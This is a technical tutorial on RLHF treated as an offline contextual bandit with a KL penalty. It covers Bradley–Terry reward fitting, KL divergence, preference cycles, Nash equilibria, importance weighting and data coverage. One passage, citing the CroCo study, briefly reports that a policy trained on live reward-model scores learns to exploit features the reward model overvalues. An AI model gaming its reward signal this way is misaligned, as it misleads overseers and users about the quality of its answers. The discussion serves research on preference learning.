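# Learning from human preferences as an offline contextual bandit with a KL constraint to a reference policy

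## Language models, preference data and the divergence between two models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It suits qualities that people recognize more easily than they can define, such as helpfulness or tone. Developers first train a model to answer requests. They then collect human comparisons between its answers, fit a scoring function to those comparisons, and adjust the model so that its answers score well, while a penalty keeps it close to the model they started with. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied this procedure to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. It is now one of several training stages, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*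 (Lambert, 2025) lists as including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response follows by multiplication. Write x for the prompt, y for the response, y_t for its t-th token, and h_t for the prompt together with all the tokens before the t-th. Then

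π(y | x) = π(y₁ | h₁) × π(y₂ | h₂) × … × π(y_T | h_T)

The last token is an end marker, so the product includes the probability that the response stops there. A response whose two words have probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, followed by an end marker with probability 0.9, has probability 0.36.

A policy, written π, gives a probability to each possible response to a given prompt, so a language model is a policy. There are too many possible responses to list with their probabilities. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and some of their tasks called for 24-token continuations, of which there are more than 10¹¹². Drawing a response is easy by comparison, because the model generates one token at a time according to its probabilities and stops at the end marker.

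A model trained only on web text continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a model given "What is the capital of France?" might go on with more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this. Developers collect prompts with good responses, called demonstrations, and train the model to raise the probability of each demonstration's tokens. The loss is the same as in the earlier training, but it applies only to the response, not the prompt. For InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned on about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Stronger models now write many of the demonstrations that people once wrote.

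The fine-tuned model usually gives sensible answers, but its training included no direct information about which of two sensible answers people would prefer. This model normally serves as the reference policy, π_ref, which stays fixed during later training and is the baseline for measuring how far the newly trained model has moved.

### Collecting comparisons

To get that missing information, developers sample two responses to a prompt from the fine-tuned model and ask a person, the labeler, to choose one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) records each choice as a triple (x, y_w, y_l), where x is the prompt, y_w is the winning response and y_l is the losing one. A preference dataset is a collection of these triples.

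Ziegler and colleagues tried asking for numerical grades early on, but people had trouble giving consistent, fine-grained numbers. Although grades would seem more informative, comparisons were almost as useful in tests on synthetic tasks. They had labelers pick the best of four responses, which spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more options. Ouyang and colleagues asked for a ranking of between four and nine responses. Ranking four responses gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, but these pairs overlap heavily. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the scoring function overfitted within a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together in one training step. Other interfaces let labelers mark how strongly they prefer a response, although developers often reduce the mark to a plain win or loss before training.

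People often disagree when comparing responses. The InstructGPT labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports 70.8% agreement between labelers on one set of summaries. On four-way comparisons, where guessing would give 25% agreement, the researchers on Ziegler's team agreed about 60% of the time. A single recorded preference is therefore closer to a weighted random draw than to a fact about which response is better.

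The judgment is also only relative, so both responses may be wrong and the preferred one merely less wrong. The judge can be a human or an AI model, and the records have the same form in either case. Developers now use AI models for part of this work, and Lambert notes that the mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest models is not public.

### From choices to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns the weighted coin into a formula. It assumes that every response has a score, here the true reward r*(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

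P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, so equal rewards give a probability of 0.50, a reward gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. Elo chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale.

The agreement rates above give a rough idea of how large the gaps are. If every pair had the same gap and labelers chose independently, 72.6% agreement would mean that each labeler picks the better response about 84% of the time, which implies a gap of about 1.6. Real pairs vary, and some are close to ties.

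The model is restrictive. If B beats A 73% of the time and A beats C 73% of the time, the reward gaps add, so B must beat C 88% of the time. The model also rules out circular preferences, which people's choices can show.

Nobody observes r*, so developers estimate it with a reward model, r̂. They typically take the fine-tuned language model and replace its final layer, which outputs next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and a complete response. They then fit it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is the same as minimizing the average over the dataset of

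−log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l))

A pair that the reward model orders correctly with a gap of 1 adds 0.31 to the total, and a pair that it orders incorrectly with the same gap adds 1.31.

Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and B beats A in 73 of 100 comparisons. Let d be the estimated gap between them. The likelihood is σ(d)⁷³ × (1 − σ(d))²⁷, which peaks where σ(d) = 0.73, so d = ln(73/27), or about 0.99. If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, such estimates approach the true values as data accumulate. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) traces this result through a long series of statistical papers.

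A language dataset rarely contains 100 comparisons of the same pair, so the reward model has to generalize from some texts to others, which it does imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which labelers agreed with one another.

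### What comparisons cannot fix

Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Take any function f(x) of the prompt alone and add it to the reward of every response to that prompt. In the Bradley–Terry formula the addition cancels:

(r*(x, y₁) + f(x)) − (r*(x, y₂) + f(x)) = r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)

Rewards of 1 and 2 therefore predict the same choices as rewards of 101 and 102, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by such a shift. The scale of the rewards, however, does affect the predicted choices. Doubling all the rewards would change a 73% preference to 88%, and the data can rule that out.

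A response that scores 3 on one prompt is thus not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that developers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and the behavior it leads to, not by its raw scores. When researchers need a definite number, they adopt a convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) requires the parameters of the reward function to sum to zero.

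The missing constant does not affect the choice of policy. Adding f(x) to the reward shifts every policy's expected reward on that prompt by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

### The divergence between two models

The penalty in the final training step needs a measure of how far a policy has moved from the reference policy. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, under one policy, of the log ratio of its probabilities to another's:

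KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Over many prompts, one takes the average of the divergences.

Consider a prompt with two possible responses, "yes" and "no". The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the trained policy gives them 0.5 each. Then

KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats

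The "yes" term is negative because the trained policy produces "yes" less often than the reference does. But the total can never be negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. The divergence also depends on the order of the policies, so averaging under the reference policy instead of the trained one gives a different value, 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.368 nats.

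In RLHF, the divergence is an average over the trained policy's own responses, so it is large when that policy often produces responses that are rare under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. A trained policy that always answered "no" would have a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, while one that always answered "yes" would have a divergence of only 0.11 nats. If the reference policy gave "no" a probability of zero, the divergence would be infinite for any trained policy that sometimes answered "no". Lambert shows that supervised fine-tuning minimizes a divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the demonstrations.

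For a response of many tokens, the product of probabilities becomes a sum once one takes logarithms:

log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = Σ_t log [π(y_t | h_t) / π_ref(y_t | h_t)]

Averaging both sides over responses drawn from π shows that KL(π‖π_ref) equals the expected sum of the per-token terms. Small changes at each token can therefore add up to a large divergence over a long response. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 8 nats on continuations of 24 tokens, or a third of a nat per token. At that divergence, the trained policy gives the tokens it samples about 1.4 times the probability that the reference gives them, in geometric average.

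The per-token form also helps in estimating the divergence. The exact divergence is a sum over infinitely many possible strings, so practitioners sample responses and average their log ratios. This estimate is unbiased but noisy, and can even be negative when the sample is small. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) replace the log ratio of each sampled token with the exact divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at that position, which requires summing only over the vocabulary. The resulting estimate is still unbiased, and its variance is never higher.

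### A running example

The calculations that follow use a single prompt with three possible responses. A is adequate, B is better, and C is a poor response that the reference policy almost never gives.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 |
| B | 0.39 | 2 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 |

The reference policy's expected reward is 0.60 × 1 + 0.39 × 2 + 0.01 × 0 = 1.38. Under the Bradley–Terry model, B beats A with probability 0.73, A beats C with probability 0.73, and B beats C with probability 0.88.

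Shifting 0.20 probability from A to B would raise the expected reward to 1.58, with a divergence of 0.08 nats from the reference policy. A policy that always answered B would have an expected reward of 2 and a divergence of ln(1/0.39), or 0.94 nats. One that always answered C would have an expected reward of 0 and a divergence of ln 100, or 4.61 nats.

If the true rewards were known and nothing else mattered, the best policy would be to always answer B. The training procedure must instead choose a policy using only the reference policy and a finite list of wins and losses. Chance decided many of the individual results, and some responses may hardly appear in the list. This is a contextual bandit problem, a one-step choice among actions, with a fixed record of past comparisons instead of new trials.

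## Treating a prompt and its response as a contextual bandit

In each round of a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees a context, picks one action and receives a reward for that action alone. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of them learns about each one only by playing it. The parts of the problem map onto language-model training as follows.

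| Part | Symbol | In language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Context distribution | ρ | The source of prompts, each an independent draw |
| Action set | Y | All possible responses, each taken whole |
| Reward function | r*(x, y) | How much people approve of response y to prompt x |
| Policy | π(y \| x) | The language model |
| Value | J(π) | Average approval of the model's responses |

The value of a policy is its expected reward over prompts and responses:

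J(π) = Σ_x ρ(x) Σ_y π(y | x) r*(x, y)

The running example has a single prompt, so the reference policy's value is 1.38 and the value of always answering B is 2. In an ordinary contextual bandit, at least one optimal policy always chooses the same action in a given context. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that with the KL penalty, the optimal policy is instead stochastic, as a language model is.

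### How the feedback differs from other learning problems

In supervised learning, each input comes with the correct output. If a photograph is labeled "cat", then "cat" is right and every other answer is wrong. A preference record contains much less information, because no label gives the best response. If a labeler picks B over A, some third response might still have beaten both.

Multi-step reinforcement learning adds a different difficulty, because an action also changes the situation in which the learner takes the next one. It is usually described as a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward at each of H steps. Zhu and colleagues obtain the contextual bandit by setting H = 1, which leaves no next state to plan for.

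A contextual bandit learner observes a numeric reward for its action, but labelers only compare responses. *The K-armed dueling bandits problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2012) studies learning from such comparisons. The learner picks two of K actions and observes only a noisy winner. This suits qualities with no natural scale, such as the taste of food. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) adds contexts. In its example, a search engine mixes two candidate rankings for a query and infers from the user's behavior which one the user prefers. The result gives no information about other rankings and no absolute score for these two.

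Preference data for language models have the same form, but a dueling-bandit learner chooses its own pairs as it learns. Researchers often measure its success by regret, which adds up the loss from every poor action it tries along the way. With a fixed dataset, the pairs have already been chosen and only the final policy matters. Dudík and colleagues also consider a learner that makes a set number of comparisons and then outputs a policy. This setting is closer to the language-model case, although the learner still decides what to compare.

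### Why a whole response can count as one action

A language model generates one token at a time, but its whole response can be treated as a single action because nothing arrives from outside while the model is writing. After each step, the new state is the text so far plus the new token. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) justifies the bandit formulation on the ground that the states are the generated tokens and the dynamics are deterministic. A chess player, by contrast, cannot settle every move in advance, because the opponent's replies are unknown. By the product formula for a response's probability, choosing the tokens one by one gives each complete response exactly the probability π(y | x), the same as choosing it in a single step.

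We also assume that people judge the finished text. In a token-level decision process, the reward is then zero at every step until the end marker, where it is r*(x, y). These rewards add up to r*(x, y), so every policy has the same value in the token-level problem as in the bandit. This still holds with the KL penalty, because the log ratios of the tokens add up to the log ratio of the response.

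Finally, the response must not affect which prompt comes next. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the usual assumption that prompts are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Without this assumption, a response could have consequences that its own score leaves out.

When all three premises hold, the choice to treat each token or the whole response as an action affects the training algorithm but not the objective. Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023) note in *Leftover Lunch* that InstructGPT treated the whole response as the action. Most standard implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, treat each token as an action.

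Treating a whole response as one action makes the action set very large. Each additional token multiplies the number of possible strings by the size of the vocabulary, so no algorithm can try every response. Theoretical work therefore assumes that rewards have some structure across responses. Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. The error in their estimated weights, measured along the directions that the data cover, then shrinks roughly as √(d/n) for n comparisons. This bound does not depend on the number of possible responses, but only because the true reward is assumed to have this form.

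The other drawback is that tokens get no individual credit. Baheti and colleagues train on an advantage, which is a response's reward minus the reference policy's expected reward on that prompt. In the running example, the advantages are 0.62 for B, −0.38 for A and −1.38 for C. Every token in a response receives the same advantage. If a long answer is good except for one wrong date, training raises the probability of the wrong date along with the rest. Comparisons with similar answers that have the right date can correct this, but that requires more data. Token-level methods can estimate how promising a partial response is, although they must learn to do so from the same scores on finished text.

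In practice, a model can still learn when each response gets only a single reward. Baheti and colleagues discard responses with a negative advantage and train on the rest. On a benchmark for helpful and harmless assistants, their methods trained a 7-billion-parameter model more stably than direct preference optimization (DPO) and reached about the same average reward.

### Conversations, tools and returning users

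A conversation fits the bandit setting if we treat the transcript so far as the prompt and the next reply as the response. This works when each reply can be judged on its own, but not when a reply affects the rewards of later replies. Suppose a request is ambiguous, and a guess earns a reward of 1 and ends the conversation, while a clarifying question earns 0 but leads to a second reply that earns 2. A learner that maximizes the reward of each reply separately will guess, even though asking the question earns more in total.

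The multi-step version treats the transcript as the state, the reply as the action and the user's next message as a random transition. It adds up the rewards, so asking is worth 2 and guessing 1. It also needs different data. In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, people compare whole trajectories, which here are conversations, and their preference depends on the difference between the summed rewards. The estimation error still shrinks roughly as √(d/n), but each comparison takes a labeler much longer.

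An agent that uses tools violates the premise that the model writes all the text added after the prompt. When the agent runs a program or searches the web, the tool's output also enters the text. Even if people judge only the final result, a string of commands fixed in advance cannot respond to a failed test. The multi-step version lets the agent react, because its transition probabilities describe what the tool may return and the policy chooses the next command after seeing the output.

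Part of the bandit mathematics still applies when transcripts include tool outputs. A transcript's probability is the product of the model's token probabilities and the probabilities of the tool's outputs. The tool-output probabilities are the same under the trained policy and the reference policy, so they cancel in the log ratio. The KL divergence between the two policies' transcripts therefore depends only on the log ratios of the model's token probabilities, averaged over transcripts from the trained policy.

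When users return, the model's earlier answers influence which prompts arrive later, even if each answer is complete and judged fairly. Someone who gets poor answers about programming may stop asking about it. The prompt distribution then depends on the policy, so a value computed with a fixed ρ no longer measures how well the model performs in use.

Comparing responses to the same prompt cannot repair this, because it leaves each prompt's constant f(x) unknown. The constants cancel when every policy faces the same prompts. If policies lead to different prompts, their total rewards include different constants, and their ranking depends on values the data do not determine. A multi-step version can treat the user's whole history as the state. Comparing whole histories from the same starting point then supplies the missing information, but someone would have to judge weeks of use at a time.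 Zhu and colleagues note that their results also extend to comparisons between responses to different prompts, which would help determine the constants.

### Preferences that no reward can represent

Both the bandit and its multi-step version assume that a true reward exists, but some patterns of preference rule that out. Suppose a prompt has three responses, a one-line answer (D), a detailed explanation (E) and a worked example (F), and the users fall into three equal groups.

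| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | D | E | F |
| 1/3 | E | F | D |
| 1/3 | F | D | E |

A randomly chosen user prefers D to E with probability 2/3, E to F with probability 2/3, and F to D with probability 2/3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two probabilities each imply a reward gap of ln 2. These gaps add, so users should prefer D to F with probability 4/5, but the actual probability is 1/3. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting rewards for the three responses are equal.

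Each user here is consistent, and the cycle comes from pooling users who disagree, a possibility that Dudík and colleagues point out. Cycles can also arise between policies when the individual responses have a strict order. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which each response is a number and the larger number always wins. One policy picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, a second from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. All three average 5, so expected reward would rank them as equal.

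*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observes that most theoretical papers model comparisons in a way that forces preferences to be transitive, which rules out cycles. Song and colleagues assume transitivity explicitly. However, Dudík and colleagues report that dueling-bandit problems in which no single action beats all the others arise regularly in practice. This evidence comes from bandit problems, so it does not show how often cycles matter for language models. Where most users agree on an order, a reward may still approximate their preferences well.

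### Preference as a two-player game

The general preference model does not assume a reward. It uses only the probability P(y ≻ y′ | x) that people prefer y to y′, and requires only that P(y ≻ y′ | x) and P(y′ ≻ y | x) add up to 1. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case.

Without rewards, "best" needs a new definition. Any policy that always gives the same answer in the cycle above loses to another such policy two times in three. Dudík and colleagues propose the von Neumann winner, a randomized policy that beats or ties every other policy. In the cycle, it gives each response with probability 1/3. Against a policy that always answers D, it wins with probability

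1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 1/2

and the same holds against E and F. In the running example, B beats both A and C, so the von Neumann winner always answers B.

Such a policy always exists, because the problem is a two-player game. Each player chooses a policy, each policy produces a response, and a person picks the winner. The players' chances of winning sum to one, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem the game has an equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. The rules are the same for both players, so each wins half the time at equilibrium, and no opponent can win more than half the time against an equilibrium policy.

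A simpler definition would choose the Borda winner, the response with the highest average win rate against the others. Dudík and colleagues reject it because duplicates can change the result. In the cycle, all three responses have an average win rate of 1/2. If we add an identical copy of F, E wins 5/9 of its comparisons with the other three, F wins 1/2 and D wins 4/9, so E becomes the Borda winner although nobody's preferences have changed. This weakness would matter for language models because they produce many near-duplicates. The von Neumann winner can split the probability of F between the two copies.

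Munos and colleagues add the KL penalty to the game. For policies π₁ and π₂, the first player maximizes and the second minimizes

P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − β KL(π₁‖π_ref) + β KL(π₂‖π_ref)

Each player pays for moving away from the reference policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains why the equilibrium is then unique: the penalty makes the objective strictly concave in the first policy and strictly convex in the second. At equilibrium, both players use the same policy π*, which satisfies

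π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(P(y ≻ π* | x) / β)

Here P(y ≻ π* | x) is the chance that y beats a response drawn from π*. Because π* appears on both sides of the equation, one has to solve for it, usually by iteration. In the earlier cycle, suppose the reference probabilities are 0.60 for D, 0.30 for E and 0.10 for F, and β = 0.1. At equilibrium, F rises to about 0.22 because it beats the common response D, E falls to about 0.17 because it loses to D, and D stays near 0.60. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same penalized game to diffusion models.

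### What a fixed dataset can guarantee in the game

Learning from a fixed dataset is harder without assuming that preferences come from a reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, some methods are guaranteed to learn a policy nearly as good as any comparison policy whose responses are well represented in the data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this condition, called single-policy coverage, is not enough for general preferences.

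Their proof uses one prompt and four responses, here called K, L, M and N. People are indifferent among K, L and M, and N never appears in the data. There are two possible worlds:

- In one, N ties with K, always beats L and always loses to M.
- In the other, N ties with L and always beats K and M.

Always answering K is a von Neumann winner in the first world, and always answering L is one in the second. The reference policy can give K and L probability 1/2 each, so the data cover both policies well. But the two worlds produce identical data, because they differ only in comparisons with N, which the reference policy never produces. A learner that answers K half the time and L half the time loses to N 75% of the time in either world.

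Huang and colleagues measure failure by the duality gap. Because the game is symmetric, this is twice the strongest opponent's margin (its win rate minus its loss rate). They show that for any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the expected gap is at least 1/8 in one of the two worlds. A gap of 1/8 means that some opponent wins about 53% of the time. Learning is difficult here because a policy's gap depends on its strongest opponent, even if the data include no comparisons of that opponent's responses. With rewards, a learner can aim to match the policies that the data cover and ignore the rest. Huang and colleagues do prove a guarantee for the game under a stronger condition, roughly that the data cover a good reply to the learned policy.

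Wu and colleagues reach a more favorable result for the penalized game. Their algorithm fits a preference model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood and outputs the equilibrium policy under that model, with no adjustment for uncertainty. If the data cover pairs of responses from the reference policy and the true preference model is among the candidates, the number of comparisons needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε. The best earlier bound for this setting grew as 1/ε², so reducing the error tenfold now takes 10 times as many comparisons instead of 100.

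The proof relies on a limit that the penalty imposes. Preference probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so every candidate equilibrium gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its reference probability. Data that cover the reference policy therefore also cover the candidates, up to a constant. That constant can be enormous. The sufficient sample size contains the factor

(8/β) × (e^(2/β) + (4/β²) e^(8/β))

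which is about 95,000 at β = 1 and more than 10³⁹ at β = 0.1. The bound gives the rate at which the error falls, but at small β it is useless for deciding how many comparisons to collect. The simulations of Wu and colleagues used six fixed actions and mostly tested learning with new comparisons, so they provide little evidence about language models trained on fixed data.

The two theorems are compatible because they use different measures of error. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) defines separate duality gaps for the original game and the penalized one. Huang and colleagues count a loss to any opponent, however far it is from the reference policy. Wu and colleagues' measure applies the KL penalty to the opponent too. In the example with K, L, M and N, if the reference policy gives K and L probability 1/2 each, it is itself the equilibrium of the penalized game, because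 K and L tie and any use of M or N incurs an infinite penalty. Its error in that game is therefore zero, even though people would prefer N to its answers 75% of the time.

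## Learning from a fixed dataset and what the data cover

A fixed preference dataset records how people compared responses that one policy produced. Training produces a different policy, which will give some of those responses more often and may give others that no labeler has seen. To evaluate the new policy, the learner has to answer the counterfactual question of how people would have judged responses that the original policy rarely or never gave.

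The same problem arises outside language modeling. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, give the example of an advertiser who learns whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement shown, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. In an offline contextual bandit, the learner has a log of past contexts, actions and rewards and cannot add to it.

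This differs from ordinary overfitting. If a photo classifier has overfitted, testing it on similar held-out photographs will reveal the problem. Huang and colleagues call the offline learner's failure causal because it comes from acting differently from the policy that produced the data. Held-out comparisons also come from that old policy, so a reward model can predict them well and still be badly wrong about the trained policy's responses.

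### Fixed labels, fresh responses and new labels

Discussions of offline training often run together three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Responses that train the policy | Human comparisons | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything fixed | Taken from the dataset | Fixed | DPO |
| Fresh responses | Sampled from the current policy | Fixed | Standard RLHF |
| New labels | Sampled from the current policy | Added as the policy changes | Online RLHF |

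DPO trains on stored comparisons without sampling from the policy. Standard RLHF samples new responses from the policy throughout training but scores them with a fixed reward model. In a third setup, people repeatedly compare responses from the current policy, and developers refit the reward model after each round. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) formalizes this third setup by letting the policy that generates the pair in round t depend on the first t − 1 observations, while the KL penalty still refers to the original policy.

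Authors use "online" in conflicting ways. Song and colleagues call standard RLHF online because it generates new responses during training. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reserves the word for settings where the learner can collect more preference data. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classifies standard RLHF as offline because a reward model trained on old labels scores the new responses. What can be learned about people's preferences depends mostly on the labels, and both DPO and standard RLHF are offline in that sense because they use a fixed set of them.

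New responses generated during training add no information about what people prefer, but they can still improve training. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of responses ranked by a fixed reward model. They varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generated the responses. The win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an AI judge, was 27.3% before training. It rose to 53.2% when the starting model generated all the responses, 81.6% when they updated the copy every 10 steps, and 83.1% when they updated it at every step.

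*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, found the reverse. With an external reward model as the scorer, DPO on stored responses climbed to about 0.6 above the baseline and stayed there, while DPO on fresh responses stayed within 0.2 of it. The paper's explanation is that a policy trained on live scores learns to exploit features that the reward model overvalues. Fresh responses seem to help as long as the reward model is accurate on them. Lanchantin and colleagues again found a benefit from fresher responses when a program checked the answers to math problems, which removes most of the risk of such exploitation. Accuracy on the Math500 test rose from 53.7% with stored responses to between 57% and 59% with fresher ones.

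### Importance weighting

One way to evaluate a new policy from a log is to fit a model of the reward and use its predictions, as RLHF does. The classical alternative, importance weighting, uses only rewards that somebody observed. It counts each logged response more heavily if the new policy would give it more often. With numeric rewards r_i for n logged responses, the estimate is

Ĵ(π) = (1/n) Σ_i w_i r_i, where w_i = π(y_i | x_i) / π_ref(y_i | x_i)

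In the running example, suppose we want to estimate the value of always answering B. Each B in the log gets a weight of 1/0.39, or 2.56, and each A or C gets zero. Since B makes up 39% of the log on average, the expected estimate is 0.39 × 2.56 × 2 = 2, which is correct. For a policy that always answers C, each C would get a weight of 100. But 37% of logs with 100 responses contain no C at all, so every response in them gets a weight of zero.

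Dudík, Langford and Li compare reward modeling with importance weighting. A reward model tends to be biased because it is fitted without regard to the policy being evaluated and may concentrate on responses that this policy seldom gives. Importance weighting is correct on average if the logging policy's probabilities are known, as they are for a language model, but its estimates vary widely from one log to another. They combine the two in a "doubly robust" estimate, which starts from the reward model's prediction and adds the average of its weighted errors on the logged data, w_i (r_i − r̂_i). This estimate is correct on average if either the reward model or the probabilities are right. On nine classification datasets converted into bandit problems, it matched the low bias of importance weighting with less variance. However, it still uses the importance weights, which become unmanageable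 for long texts.

The weight of a text is the product of one ratio per token. Suppose that at every position the reference policy chooses between two tokens with probability 0.5 each, while the new policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8. Under the reference policy the weight always averages 1, so its variance is the average squared weight minus 1. For one token the average squared weight is

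0.5 × 1.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 1.04

If the choices are independent, it is 1.04^T for a text of T tokens.

| Tokens | Average squared weight | KL divergence (nats) | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 24 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 51 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| 500 | 330 million | 10.1 | 24,000 |

A typical 500-token text from the reference policy has a weight of about 0.00004. The average weight is 1 only because very rare texts have very large weights, and a dataset of ordinary size will probably contain none of them.

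The variance somewhat exaggerates the difficulty. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions a sample of roughly exp(KL) is both necessary and sufficient. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that exp(KL) can never exceed the average squared weight and may be far below it. For 500 tokens, exp(KL) is about 24,000 responses instead of hundreds of millions, although this figure is rough because the logarithm of the weight varies by several nats from text to text. Even this smaller number grows exponentially with length. Short texts can also require large samples if the policy changes a lot at each token. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, allowed their positive-sentiment policy a divergence of 10 nats on continuations of only 24 tokens.

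Importance weights still have a smaller role, which is to correct for responses that a slightly older version of the policy wrote. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, attribute this mismatch to training systems that generate responses in large batches and update the policy several times on each batch. Many algorithms control the variance by clipping the ratio at each token. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) instead takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, because changes at a few tokens can otherwise make the weight of the whole response fluctuate dramatically. In the 500-token example, this would turn a weight of 24,000 into 1.02. The estimate is then stable but biased, as Shen and colleagues point out, and none of these corrections can add human judgments that are missing from the dataset.

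### Measuring coverage

Coverage describes how well the data-generating policy samples the responses that another policy would give. If the data come from the reference policy, we can measure it by the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities or by the average ratio:

C_max(π) = max over x and y of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

C^π = E_π[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = Σ_x ρ(x) Σ_y π(y | x)² / π_ref(y | x)

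Song and colleagues use the largest ratio, and Huang and colleagues use the average. Low values mean good coverage, and both measures equal 1 for the reference policy. The average ratio equals the average squared importance weight, so it too can grow exponentially with the length of a response.

| Policy in the running example | Largest ratio | Average ratio C^π |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 1 |
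| C doubled to 0.02, A and B scaled down | 2 | 1.01 |
| Always answer B | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Always answer C | 100 | 100 |

The measures differ for the policy that doubles the probability of C. Its largest ratio is 2, but its average ratio is almost 1 because it rarely produces C.

The average ratio limits how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. Let e(x, y) be the error r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y), once the unknown constant for each prompt has a fixed value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

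E_π[|e|] ≤ √(C^π × E_ref[e²])

where E_ref is the average over the reference policy's responses. Suppose the mean squared error on those responses is 0.01. The average error is then at most √(2.56 × 0.01), or 0.16, for always answering B, but it could be as large as √(100 × 0.01), or 1, for always answering C. A reward model that is perfect on A and B and overrates C by 1 reaches that limit, and a test on the reference policy's own responses would barely register the mistake.

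Guarantees for offline methods differ in which policies the data must cover. Under single-policy coverage, the number of comparisons a method needs depends on C^π for the policy we want to match. If that policy always answers B, C^π is 2.6, however poorly the data cover C. Huang and colleagues add that a method with this guarantee is never much worse than the reference policy, whose coefficient is 1. Such methods usually rely on pessimism, giving low scores to responses with little data. Under all-policy coverage, the number of comparisons depends on the largest C^π among the policies the learner might output. In the example this is 100, because a learner that relies on its reward model everywhere might always answer C.

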